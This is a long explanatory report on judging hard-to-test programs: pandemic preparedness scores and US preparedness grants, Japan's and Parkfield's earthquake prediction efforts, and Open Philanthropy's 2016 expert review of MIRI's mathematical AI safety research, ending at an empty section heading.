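By day 500 of the pandemic, island countries had about 121 fewer excess deaths per 100,000 people than otherwise similar countries, according to Rose and colleagues' model. Islands can close their borders more easily, and a country that keeps a virus out needs fewer hospital beds and contact tracers. Many small islands have low preparedness scores, so analyzing them together with other countries can hide a link between high scores and low mortality.

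*The Global Health Security Index*, by Boyd, Baker and Wilson, summarizes their December 2025 study, which analyzed 47 islands and 142 other jurisdictions separately. The study compared preparedness scores from 2019, set before the pandemic could influence them, with age-adjusted excess deaths, taking account of income and corruption. Higher scores went with lower excess mortality in the non-island jurisdictions, but there was no meaningful relationship in the islands. Average excess mortality was 59 per 100,000 in the islands and 193 elsewhere.

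Boyd and colleagues' model predicts that a non-island country with 100 excess deaths per 100,000 people would have 26.7 fewer if its preparedness score were 10 points higher. By the same formula, a country starting at 200 would have about 43 fewer. The reduction depends on the starting death rate because the researchers used the cube root of mortality, which they did to stop a few countries with extreme death rates from dominating the results.

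*Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* (2026), a summary of the same research, argues that researchers should have been more suspicious when the early results contradicted what they had good reason to expect. That is fair, but researchers should be just as careful with results they like.

The island study takes its excess deaths from the Global Burden of Disease Study, which IHME also leads, so it is not a fully independent check on Ledesma and colleagues' result. It also classifies the United Kingdom as an island, despite the Channel Tunnel and the country's heavy international traffic. This removes one of the index's best-known failures from the non-island group, where the index performs well. Reclassifying one country out of 142 would probably not change the result much, but the example shows that being an island is only a rough measure of whether a country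 can control its borders.

### Preparedness or wealth

Rich countries can afford better laboratories, but they also have better housing, healthier citizens and more vaccine. Any of these advantages could explain why countries with high scores had fewer deaths. In 2024 Dieleman, Hulland and colleagues argued in *BMJ Global Health* that studies of preparedness scores must properly account for national income. Boyd and colleagues tried to address this criticism.

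Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, used recorded deaths instead of modeled counts. They included only the 59 countries that had an index score and complete monthly death records from 2015 to 2024. For each country, they projected the 2015 to 2019 trend forward and calculated how far actual deaths exceeded it. Countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, so the link is not just a product of IHME's models.

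When Jang and colleagues separated the advanced economies from the emerging ones, the link between score and excess deaths weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. The advanced economies averaged 57.9 on the index and the emerging ones 47.4, and the emerging ones had more excess deaths. A line fitted to all 59 countries would therefore slope downward even if the score made no difference within either group. Jang and colleagues concluded that the index works better as a sign of a country's general capacity than as a predictor of deaths among similar countries.

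The failure to find a link within each group is limited evidence that none exists, because each group is small and a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The sample also contains few poor countries, where basic laboratories and surveillance might matter most.

The three newer studies agree that the risk environment is the part of the index most closely related to deaths. In Ledesma and colleagues' study, this category had a correlation of −0.59 with mortality and was the only one whose link held with all three sets of excess death estimates. One subindicator, government effectiveness, correlated more strongly with mortality (−0.60) than the whole index did (−0.39). The correlations for exercising response plans (−0.12) and emergency response operations (−0.03) did not differ significantly from zero.

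The part of the index that best predicts deaths is the part that preparedness programs have the least power to change, which is awkward for a funder. A government can pay for an exercise this year, but no preparedness grant can quickly make a government effective.

*The Inequality–Pandemic Cycle*, an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, argues that economic inequality has predicted how countries fared and that preparedness measures have not. The newer studies contradict the claim about preparedness measures, at least for comparisons across all countries. They are compatible with the claim about inequality, and *Flawed data, and hasty Covid-19 conclusions got preparedness wrong* reports that lower inequality was associated with better outcomes in non-island countries.

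### Whether a score has to predict deaths

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up to review the handling of COVID-19, concluded that the scores needed a fundamental reassessment because they had failed to predict results. It wanted measures that show how well a system works under real stress, including where coordination and decision-making might fail.

Defenders of the scores reply that they were never meant as predictions. Rose and colleagues compare the index to a survey of a town's fire safety. Inspectors can check that the alarms work and that people have practiced evacuating. The alarms are worth having even though inspectors cannot know whether people will ignore them in a fire.

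Another argument for the scores is accountability. WHO's members have treaty obligations to detect and report outbreaks, and scores help them check one another's progress. Other governments can see whether one has built a laboratory it promised, but they cannot hold it to a promise of wise leadership or public trust. Scores also show donors where money is needed. For these purposes, the capacities only have to be necessary for a good response, not sufficient.

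If the capacities are necessary, all countries with low scores should have done badly, though those with high scores might have done well or badly. But many islands scored poorly and still had few excess deaths because they kept the virus out. Rose and colleagues also found signs that some countries built missing capacities during the pandemic. At most, then, the capacities were necessary for countries that could neither close their borders nor catch up in time.

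The fire alarm comparison also assumes the point in dispute. People know that alarms save lives because fires are common and investigators can compare buildings with and without alarms. There is no similar evidence for most of the 140 questions in the index. The near-zero correlations for exercises and emergency operations do not support spending on either, but they also do not show that these activities are useless, since a score drawn from public documents may not reflect whether an exercise was any good.

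The early studies were weaker evidence than the Independent Panel thought, and the claim that scores have no relation to deaths now looks wrong, but the Panel's proposal does not depend on that claim. An inventory is useful for finding a country that has no laboratory, but a funder who wants to know whether a health department can run a vaccination campaign needs to see it run one, in an emergency or a realistic exercise.

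### What US preparedness grants track

BARDA pays for drugs and vaccines, but state and local health departments have to get them to patients. HHS supports this work through two grant programs, which together cost almost $900 million a year. In fiscal year 2024, CDC awarded $654 million through the Public Health Emergency Preparedness program, and ASPR awarded $240 million through the Hospital Preparedness Program.

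HHS has defined 15 capabilities for public health agencies and four for health care. One is the ability to arrange medical care for hundreds or thousands of people at once. GAO reported in February 2026 that HHS does not collect information on whether the recipients have these capabilities. It tracks whether they complete required activities over five years, including writing plans, training staff and holding exercises. The public health program requires 34 activities and the hospital program requires 29.

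| What HHS could measure | Example | Does HHS track it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | The state held an exercise for a biological attack | Yes |
| Capabilities | The state could care for thousands of patients | No |
| Outcomes | Fewer people died because of the grant | Not observable before an emergency |

Under rules HHS issued in 2019, recipients had to assess their own capabilities every year, and HHS explained which capability each activity was meant to build. HHS dropped both practices in 2024. Officials said they wanted to reduce paperwork and had changed the focus of the programs. CDC also said that capabilities are hard to measure in a standard way because states face different threats.

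The second reason has some merit. The ability to handle hurricanes matters more in Florida than in Minnesota. But the Federal Emergency Management Agency collects this kind of information from its own grant recipients every year, so the difficulty can be overcome.

GAO interviewed or received answers from officials in eight jurisdictions, including California, New York City and Puerto Rico. Officials in three of them said that scarce resources would go to the required activities, which could leave some capabilities neglected. Eight jurisdictions are too few to show how common this problem is, but it is an example of Goodhart's law. A state that needs nurses more than another planning document will still write the document, because its funding depends on it.

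GAO recommended that HHS collect information on capabilities and gaps, and HHS agreed. Bringing back the old self-assessments would be only a modest improvement, because states might overstate their abilities to avoid looking bad or understate them to get more money.

HHS may already have the best evidence in the reports that recipients must submit after every required exercise and after responding to a real emergency. These reports describe what worked and what failed, which is close to what the Independent Panel asked for. GAO suggested using them to assess capabilities. If HHS set targets for exercises in advance, such as how many people a clinic should vaccinate in a day, it could compare results across states and over time.

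### The review of the National Biodefense Strategy

The federal government has also struggled to assess its own preparedness. In September 2018 the White House issued the National Biodefense Strategy, which covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks. It listed more than 240 activities and required federal agencies to report all their biodefense programs to a coordination team led by HHS. The team would look for gaps and duplication, and the results would guide agencies' budgets.

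GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) examined the first year of this work. GAO interviewed officials at eight agencies, who mostly thought the process was well designed. But HHS had not documented how the team would analyze the data. Officials at four agencies did not know how their information would help identify gaps or set priorities. Some officials warned that the results could be unreliable because agencies had hurried to meet the deadline and might have submitted incomplete data.

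The team also had no method for counting capabilities outside the federal government. State health departments, private hospitals and companies own many of the resources that the country would need in an outbreak. Leaving these out could lead analysts to find a shortage where there was none, or to miss one because they assumed that hospitals had spare beds.

The president had instructed agencies to agree on measures of progress and submit them for approval within 120 days of the strategy's release, or by January 2019. A year after that deadline, the White House still had not approved them. GAO published its findings on February 19, 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. The United States had ranked first in the world for preparedness four months earlier, even though its government had not agreed on how to measure its own preparedness.

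HHS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. In 2022 a new strategy replaced the old one and abolished the coordination team. GAO then closed its recommendation on managing the change between agencies as "no longer valid". For the same reason, it closed a separate recommendation that the team define which capabilities the country needs for a major biological incident.

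## Earthquake prediction programs in Japan and California

Japan's earthquake prediction program began in 1965. It did not predict the Kobe earthquake of 1995, which killed 6,434 people, or the Tohoku earthquake of 2011, which killed more than 15,000. A much smaller experiment at Parkfield, California, also failed, and the failure was easy to see because its scientists had published a deadline for the earthquake they predicted.

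### The Tokai earthquake and the 1978 law

An earthquake prediction gives a time, place and magnitude precise enough for people to act on, usually days or hours ahead. A long-term forecast gives only the probability of an earthquake over years or decades. Short-term prediction depends on precursors, which are measurable changes that occur shortly before an earthquake, such as tilting ground, small foreshocks or unusual water levels in wells.

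Hopes for earthquake prediction were high in the 1970s. In 1975 Chinese officials predicted a large earthquake and evacuated the city of Haicheng before it struck. Scholz (1997) recounts in *What Ever Happened to Earthquake Prediction?* that American visitors later found that the prediction had relied on an unusually strong series of foreshocks and had produced no method that others could use. In 1976 an earthquake that nobody predicted killed 250,000 people in Tangshan.

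That same year Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, said it would not be surprising if a great earthquake struck the Tokai region "tomorrow". Tokai lies on the Pacific coast southwest of Tokyo, and its last great earthquake was in 1854. *Introduction to Professor Usami's Review in 1974* (Koketsu, 2006) reports that the prediction budget for national universities then roughly tripled from one phase of the program to the next.

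In 1978 Japan passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act. The Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) monitored instruments across Tokai around the clock, and from 1979 a committee of scientists was on call to interpret unusual readings. If they concluded that an earthquake there was imminent, the prime minister would issue a warning. Officials could then stop trains and road traffic, evacuate public buildings and restrict financial transactions, according to the historian Kerry Smith's *Earthquake Prediction in (Modern) Japan*.

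Prediction could work only if the earthquake produced precursors, the instruments detected them, and the scientists recognized them in time. Nobody had shown that any of these would happen. According to Japan Up Close (2019), Robert Geller, an American seismologist at the University of Tokyo, later objected that Japan had passed the law before anyone could test the prediction.

### Reviewers who also proposed the program

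The people best qualified to judge Japan's prediction program often depended on it for their budgets. The Geodesy Council, which advised the education ministry, proposed the program in the 1960s, reviewed it in 1997 and proposed its replacement in August 1998. The Earthquake Research Institute at the University of Tokyo carried out much of the research, and from 2000 it also hosted the committee that coordinated the national program, according to the institute's *Earthquake Prediction Research Center*.

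Down To Earth's *Delayed warning* reported that Japan had spent about $1 billion on earthquake prediction over thirty years by 1992, and that an official review could not objectively identify several unusual phenomena as precursors. The 1997 review conceded that the program had failed. Down To Earth's *Can't tell or foretell* (1997) put the annual budget at $145 million and reported that the program was about to close.

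The next year, the Geodesy Council nevertheless proposed another research program with "Earthquake Prediction" in its name. There were good scientific reasons to keep studying earthquakes, but a council of earthquake scientists was poorly placed to judge whether prediction research deserved the money more than stronger buildings did.

Seiya Uyeda, a geophysicist who still believed in short-term prediction, accused the program's leaders of using it to fund ordinary seismology. In *On Earthquake Prediction in Japan* (2013), he argued that most of the money had gone to seismic networks, although he expected most precursors to be non-seismic, such as electrical or chemical signals. He wanted more money for research on those precursors, so he had an interest in the argument too. But he and Geller, who thought prediction was hopeless, agreed that the program had not delivered what it promised.

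### What changed after Kobe and Tohoku

After the Kobe earthquake, the Japanese government set up the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, which moved the emphasis from short-term prediction to long-term forecasts and estimates of how strongly the ground would shake. According to Uyeda, the government's other earthquake projects came to receive far more money than the prediction program.

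The program's name changed more slowly than its aims:

| Years | Name | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1965–1998 | Earthquake prediction program, in seven phases | Find precursors and predict earthquakes |
| 1999–2008 | New Observation and Research Program for Earthquake Prediction | Understand how earthquakes develop |
| 2009–2013 | Observation and Research Program for Prediction of Earthquakes and Volcanic Eruptions | Build forecasting systems based on physics |
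| From 2014 | Earthquake and Volcano Hazards Observation and Research Program | Help reduce damage from disasters |

Japan kept the word "prediction" in its program's name for nearly two decades after the Kobe earthquake and dropped it only after the Tohoku earthquake. The magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake struck a zone that official maps had rated as less likely to have a great earthquake than Tokai and the coast to its southwest.

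The Tokai warning system lasted even longer. In September 2017 a government panel concluded that scientists could not make the accurate predictions that the 1978 law assumed. That November JMA replaced its Tokai alerts with information about the risk of an earthquake along the whole Nankai Trough, an undersea plate boundary with Tokai at its eastern end. The government left the law in force but stopped planning to issue warnings under it.

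### Geller's criticism and the replies

Geller had criticized the program before Kobe. In a 1997 essay, which the Seismological Society of America (1997) reprinted, he argued that whether a small earthquake grows into a large one depends on fine details that nobody can measure. He also suggested that a prediction would justify closing schools and factories only if it had at least a 50% chance of being right and was accurate to within a day, 50 kilometers and half a unit of magnitude. He admitted that he was "pulling some numbers out of a hat", but prediction methods could still be tested against them.

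He thought officials judged prediction projects by how valuable success would be and neglected how likely it was. The German government had given one such project about $2 million for a year, apparently without peer review. A small chance of saving thousands of lives can justify spending that much, but a funder has to estimate that chance, and decades of failed attempts were evidence that it was low.

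In *Shake-up time for Japanese seismology* (2011), published after the Tohoku earthquake, Geller called on Japan to abandon the Tokai system. The news agency AFP quoted him in *Japan's seismologists blinded to March 11 quake* (2011) as saying it was time to "tell the public frankly that earthquakes cannot be predicted". He also wanted the government to repeal the 1978 law and have outsiders review the research impartially.

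Geller also attacked the long-term forecasts, showing in a later presentation that areas rated especially dangerous had been quiet since 1979, while the earthquakes at Kobe, Tohoku and Kumamoto (2016) had struck lower-rated areas. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because lower-rated areas cover much more of Japan. Suppose one zone has an 80% chance of a damaging earthquake in thirty years and fifty others have a 4% chance each. Forecasters should then expect 0.8 earthquakes in the dangerous zone and 2 in the others combined. A fair test would compare the number of earthquakes in each category with the number forecast.

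Seismologists replied that the program had taught them a great deal. Yamaoka noted in a summary of the program's results that the 2003 Tokachi-oki earthquake off Hokkaido broke mainly the same area of the plate boundary as an earthquake in 1952. This supported the theory that certain patches of a fault stick and break repeatedly. The program's instruments also help locate earthquakes quickly and measure how the ground moves.

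The fear of a Tokai earthquake also led local governments to strengthen buildings. In Shizuoka Prefecture, which includes much of the region, 95.5% of the buildings at the main disaster hospitals were earthquake-resistant in 2015, compared with 85.2% nationally, according to *How Should Disaster Base Hospitals Prepare for Dialysis Therapy after Earthquakes?*.

These benefits don't show that the prediction program was a good investment, because Japan could have built seismic networks without promising predictions, and the belief that an earthquake will come eventually is reason enough to strengthen a hospital. The promise of a warning may even have reduced the pressure to prepare elsewhere. Geller thought prediction drew attention away from practical precautions, and noted that a faster rescue might have saved a quarter to a third of those who died at Kobe.

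### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield is a tiny town on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart. The last two were very similar, and each came 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock.

William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) assumed that stress builds up on the fault at a constant rate, that the fault breaks when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and that each earthquake releases the same amount. The earthquakes should then be evenly spaced. The 1934 earthquake came about ten years too early, so they treated it as an exception that a foreshock had triggered. Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, fitted a straight line to the dates of the other five:

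year = 1836.2 + 21.7 × n

where n is the earthquake's place in the sequence. For the seventh, n = 7 gives early 1988. The 95% confidence interval was 5.2 years either side, so they expected the earthquake before 1993.

The narrow interval depended on leaving out the 1934 date. Fitting the same kind of line to all six dates gives 1983, plus or minus about 17 years, so the interval would have ended in about 2000.

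Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, criticized this omission and the way Bakun and Lindh had used the confidence interval. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance that the earthquake comes before the interval and a 2.5% chance that it comes after. By 1985 everyone knew it had not come early, so Savage argued that a one-sided interval, with the whole 5% on the late side, would have been more appropriate. The one-sided interval ended in October 1991.

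The National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), which advised USGS, endorsed the forecast, the first earthquake prediction it had approved. USGS and the state of California each provided $1 million for instruments. Scientists installed more than 20 networks to measure small earthquakes, movement along the fault, water levels, magnetic fields and other possible precursors.

### The review after the deadline

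By late 1992 the forecast earthquake had not occurred, and NEPEC asked eight people to evaluate the experiment. NEPEC had endorsed the forecast, so it was indirectly reviewing its own decision, but none of the eight worked for USGS. Most were university scientists, including Kiyoo Mogi, a leading figure in Japan's prediction program.

NEPEC's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993) concluded that Bakun and Lindh's model was too simple, because new analysis had shown that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes differed more than the model allowed. Their 95% probability of an earthquake by 1993 accounted for uncertainty about the dates but assumed that the model was right. The report said the forecast should also have included the chance that the model was wrong. For example, if Bakun and Lindh had given their model a 60% chance of being right, and other models had put the probability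 of an earthquake by 1993 at 50%, the overall probability would have been 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 50%, or 77%.

The reviewers recommended continuing anyway. Other researchers put the chance of an earthquake at about 10% a year, the highest estimate for any specific place in the United States. Closing the experiment would save only about $600,000 a year, because USGS would still have to pay most of the scientists. Moving the instruments to a city would be premature, since nobody knew which, if any, could detect a precursor.

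They also found management problems. Outside experts had not reviewed the experiment regularly, some researchers were slow to share data, and project leaders had changed too often.

The experiment at least gave officials some practice. In October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake triggered the only alert at the highest level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The state warned local officials in less than an hour. No larger earthquake followed, which was the more likely outcome.

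### What the 2004 earthquake showed

The magnitude 6.0 earthquake came on September 28, 2004, almost twelve years after the deadline. The reviewers' estimate of 10% a year fit this outcome better than the original forecast did. At that rate, there was about a 29% chance that the earthquake would not come before then.

The instruments recorded the earthquake in more detail than any before it, but they detected no statistically significant precursor. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake* (Harris and Arrowsmith, 2006) reports that there was no magnitude 5 foreshock this time. The area where the rupture began was probably less than 30 meters across, and the earliest part of the rupture released less energy than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. If large earthquakes begin that small, there may be no warning that even an excellent network could detect.

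One earthquake cannot show that precursors never occur. If half of all such earthquakes had detectable precursors, there would still be a 50% chance of finding none at Parkfield. But the Parkfield result was better evidence than a search through old records, because scientists had chosen the place and the measurements in advance. Researchers reported many apparent precursors to the Kobe earthquake, but they had identified them only afterward. If 200 instruments each give an unusual reading in 2% of weeks, an average of four will do so in any given week, and a researcher who looks back after an earthquake will find them.

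The earthquake also differed from the forecast in its direction, rupturing northwest rather than southeast as Bakun and Lindh had expected. Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argued that an earthquake of this general description was reasonably likely by chance. They also warned that later versions of the model had more adjustable parts and were therefore harder to prove wrong.

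Bakun accepted the result. He, Aagaard and colleagues (2005) wrote in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* that "reliable short-term earthquake prediction still is not achievable". They recommended improving estimates of where the ground would shake hardest.

### A deadline and an open-ended promise

| | Tokai | Parkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Expected earthquake | About magnitude 8 | About magnitude 6 |
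| Deadline | None | Before 1993, with 95% confidence |
| By December 2026 | No earthquake | Earthquake in 2004 |
| When officials conceded the problem | The 1997 review of the national program; the Tokai alerts continued until 2017 | The review of 1992–93 |

Ishibashi's warning that the Tokai earthquake might come "tomorrow" set no deadline, so thirty years without the earthquake did not disprove it. Each quiet year could even seem to increase the danger, since stress was still building up. Parkfield's scientists had used similar reasoning, but they had forecast an earthquake by 1993 and had to explain why it had not happened.

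USGS was right to continue the Parkfield experiment after the deadline, because the instruments were in place, keeping them running was cheap, and the earthquake was still likely to come. It continued with a more modest forecast and a clearer purpose, which was to record the earthquake and find out whether precursors existed.

A narrow deadline would have been harder to justify at Tokai, where great earthquakes are a century or more apart. But Japanese officials could have tested their method on large earthquakes elsewhere in Japan. They could have stated in advance which readings would count as a precursor, then checked how often those readings came before an earthquake and how often they were false alarms. Parkfield served as this kind of test, as a substitute for more populated places. A false alarm there also caused much less disruption than one at Tokai, which would have stopped trains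 around Tokyo.

### The Nankai Trough advisories

Japan now tells the public when the risk of a great Nankai Trough earthquake has risen, without predicting that one will happen. If an earthquake of at least magnitude 6.8 strikes in or near the zone, or instruments detect unusual movement on the plate boundary, JMA calls a panel of experts. After a magnitude 7 earthquake, JMA can issue an advisory, and people should then check their supplies and be ready to flee but otherwise carry on as usual for a week. After a magnitude 8 earthquake on the boundary, JMA can issue a stronger warning, and people who could not escape a tsunami in time should evacuate beforehand.

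JMA issued its first advisory on August 8, 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Kyushu. Some trains slowed and some beaches closed, but no great earthquake followed. In January 2025 a magnitude 6.6 earthquake struck the same area, and the panel met but found no need for an advisory.

The advisories are based on counts of past earthquakes around the world. Of 1,437 earthquakes of at least magnitude 7, six had a magnitude 8 earthquake nearby within a week, or about 0.4%. The official estimate in early 2025 was an 80% chance over thirty years, which is about 0.1% in an ordinary week. An advisory therefore means the risk is about four times as high as usual but still very small. One quiet week is almost no evidence of whether the 0.4% is right, but anyone can check the count. The Japan Times' *Earthquake advisories can save lives* (2018) defended this kind of warning against critics of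 the Tokai system.

In September 2025 the government's Earthquake Research Committee changed its estimate of the long-term probability from about 80% to "60% to 90% or higher" and published a second calculation, based only on the dates of past earthquakes, that gave 20% to 50%. The higher range also uses the rise of the land at one port in past earthquakes and assumes that a larger movement means a longer wait until the next earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith found that this assumption had failed at Parkfield, although it might still hold for much larger earthquakes. The committee considered both calculations scientifically reasonable but preferred to emphasize the higher one to encourage preparation. This could save lives, but it makes the published figure a less neutral guide to how much preparation is worth paying for.

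In July 2026 a study of the seabed found that the stuck part of the Nankai boundary changes more than scientists had thought, according to the South China Morning Post's *Japan’s deadliest fault line shifts, frustrating megaquake forecasts* (2026).

JMA also runs an early warning system, which detects earthquakes that have already started and can alert people seconds before the strongest shaking arrives. Unlike a prediction system, it is tested often. On October 16, 2026, it wrongly estimated a smaller earthquake at magnitude 9.9 and issued a false alarm (People's Daily, *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning*, 2026). JMA canceled the alert within minutes and identified the cause the same day.

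On November 8, six days after Japan launched a new Disaster Management Agency, a magnitude 5.7 earthquake shook Aichi Prefecture, near Tokai. JMA's panel saw no sign that a great earthquake had become more likely, according to News On Japan's *Major Earthquake Could Strike Japan at Any Time*. The panel's chairman, Naoshi Hirata, who had helped plan the national prediction program, said that the earthquake "will not lead to a Nankai Trough megaquake". This claim was firmer than the panel's finding supported, though he added that a great earthquake could come at any time and that people should prepare.

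## Open Philanthropy's expert review of MIRI

Mathematical research on how to make a future AI system safe can't be checked against what happens, as the Parkfield earthquake forecast eventually was, until someone builds the system. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had to decide how much of this research to fund at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It consulted a panel of experts and published an unusually frank account of their opinions. MIRI then published its replies, along with predictions it had made before the reviews came in.

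### MIRI and Agent Foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's account of its history, Yudkowsky had assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He decided he was wrong, and around 2003 the organization turned to what people now call the alignment problem. In 2013 it began to concentrate on a mathematical research program called Agent Foundations.

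The program studies how an ideal reasoner should form beliefs and make decisions, leaving aside how to build one efficiently. In *2018 Update*, Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's executive director during the 2016 review, described the aim as "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a topic without talking nonsense. He did not expect the results to tell engineers directly how to build a safe system. He cited Yudkowsky's comparison with people trying to land on the Moon before anyone has discovered Newtonian mechanics.

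Most of the work under review concerned logical uncertainty. Suppose someone asks whether the trillionth digit of pi is 5. Ordinary probability theory allows only the answers 0% and 100%, because the digit follows from mathematics. A person with no time to calculate it would sensibly say 10%. MIRI wanted a theory of how to assign such probabilities, since an AI system will also lack the time to work out everything that follows from what it knows.

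### How the review worked

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, and MIRI sent five:

| Result | Subject | Reviewers for Open Philanthropy | Outside reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | How a theorem-proving program can reason about programs like itself | 2 advisors | 1 |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Logical uncertainty | 2 advisors | 2 |
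| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logic | 2 advisors | 2 |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Learning patterns when answers arrive late | 2 advisors | 2 |
| Logical induction (not yet written up) | Doing both of these at once | 1 advisor and 1 program officer | None |

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. It also hired seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, although the reviewer counts it gave for the individual papers add up to only seven. MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep the logical induction result confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, reviewed it, after seeing a presentation.

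Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda, in many conversations with MIRI's staff. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked about MIRI's management, staffing and budget. Dewey, Beckstead, the technical advisors and Open Philanthropy's director, Holden Karnofsky, then met for a day to compare impressions.

The review was meant to assess both relevance, meaning whether solving the problems in MIRI's agenda would make advanced AI less dangerous, and progress, meaning how far MIRI had got with those problems. Because the two were assessed separately, a reviewer could think a proof was good and still doubt that it was needed. The outside reviewers mainly judged how new, difficult and well argued the results were, which a computer science professor can do without any opinion about AI risk. Dewey and the four advisors judged relevance.

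The advisors were well informed but had their own views about what the field should do. As MIRI (2016) pointed out when it announced the grant, all four had just co-authored "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which proposed research much closer to ordinary machine learning than MIRI's. They were therefore comparing MIRI's approach with alternatives that included their own, whereas the earthquake scientists in Japan reviewed a program that paid for their own field. Christiano had also worked with MIRI, and Open Philanthropy left out older papers partly to avoid asking him to judge his own work.

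### What the reviewers concluded

The advisors generally did not think solving MIRI's problems would be crucial. Some thought solutions could help but would be hard to find. They agreed most strongly that the work was unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Open Philanthropy concluded that Agent Foundations had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might support, but called this judgment particularly tentative.

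Most reviewers found MIRI's progress technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, which its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have written. *Optimal Predictors* divided its reviewers. Open Philanthropy considered the five results about what one could expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student over the course of 1-3 years". The advisors thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

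That sentence covers only five results, not all the work MIRI had funded with its budget, which was $1.65 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy had asked for a selection that favored newer staff, because it wanted to know what an additional researcher would contribute.

One outside reviewer said that *Inductive Coherence* needed natural examples in which its method gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. Another found gaps in the main proof of *Asymptotic Convergence* that MIRI could probably repair. An advisor preferred research like double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how well actions will turn out.

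### Why MIRI received $500,000

Open Philanthropy had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for MIRI to hire four to six more researchers. It decided against this mainly because of the reviews. It thought it could defend any figure from zero to $1.5 million, and settled on $500,000 for one year as the amount that best signaled its attitude.

The main argument for funding MIRI at all was that the panel might be wrong. MIRI had worked on AI risk for years when hardly anyone else did, so few people were clearly qualified to judge its work. Christiano had thought about the subject longest of the four advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI, perhaps because he understood the problem better. If the research was more valuable than it looked, other funders were unlikely to pay for it.

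Open Philanthropy also gave reasons to support MIRI that did not depend on the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem publicly and in depth as early as 2001. It had helped other researchers and organizations get started, and it added people to a very small field. Its staff had also spent a lot of time on the review, and Open Philanthropy felt it owed them something for that. However, Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem.

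The value of the grant also depended on what other donors did. MIRI's regular fundraiser that autumn brought in $589,248, short of its $750,000 goal, although later donations made up the difference. In a discussion below MIRI's appeal, Soares worried that donors might be leaving Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI. Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI, suspected that the published review had discouraged them. If either was right, part of the $500,000 grant would have replaced other donations.

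### MIRI's predictions and replies

Before sending out the papers, Beckstead asked Soares to predict the reviews. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, published the probabilities he had given:

| Paper | Predicted outside reaction: bad | Middling | Good | Actual outside reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |
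| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, including the advisors |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unimpressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Unimpressed, with doubts about a proof |

MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably not be impressed without long conversations, whether or not it had made progress. Yudkowsky's reason, given in an email before the review, was that he expected the most useful ideas in alignment to be simple ones that look obvious afterward. He thought a difficult proof was more likely to be a sign that MIRI was still struggling with a confusing subject.

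Soares accepted much of the criticism. One reviewer wrote that *Asymptotic Convergence* added very little to what was already known, and Soares agreed with nearly all of that review. He had not expected anyone to call the result incorrect, but he conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". His colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

He disagreed about what the papers showed. *Inductive Coherence* gave a method whose probabilities respect logic, so that the chances of the ten possible values of a digit of pi never add up to more than 100%. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a method that learns from patterns, so that after enough digits it treats all ten values as equally likely. Neither method was hard to find, but MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple ways of achieving the two properties were incompatible. Working out how to achieve both led to logical induction, which MIRI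 considered a much more important result.

Soares traced the disagreement about relevance to two beliefs. He thought it would be very hard to align smarter-than-human AI unless its designers understood in principle how it reasoned. He also thought basic research could lead people to first develop a kind of AI that was easier to understand than deep learning. An advisor who rejected both beliefs could understand MIRI's mathematics and still see little reason to fund it.

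### The dispute over the choice of papers

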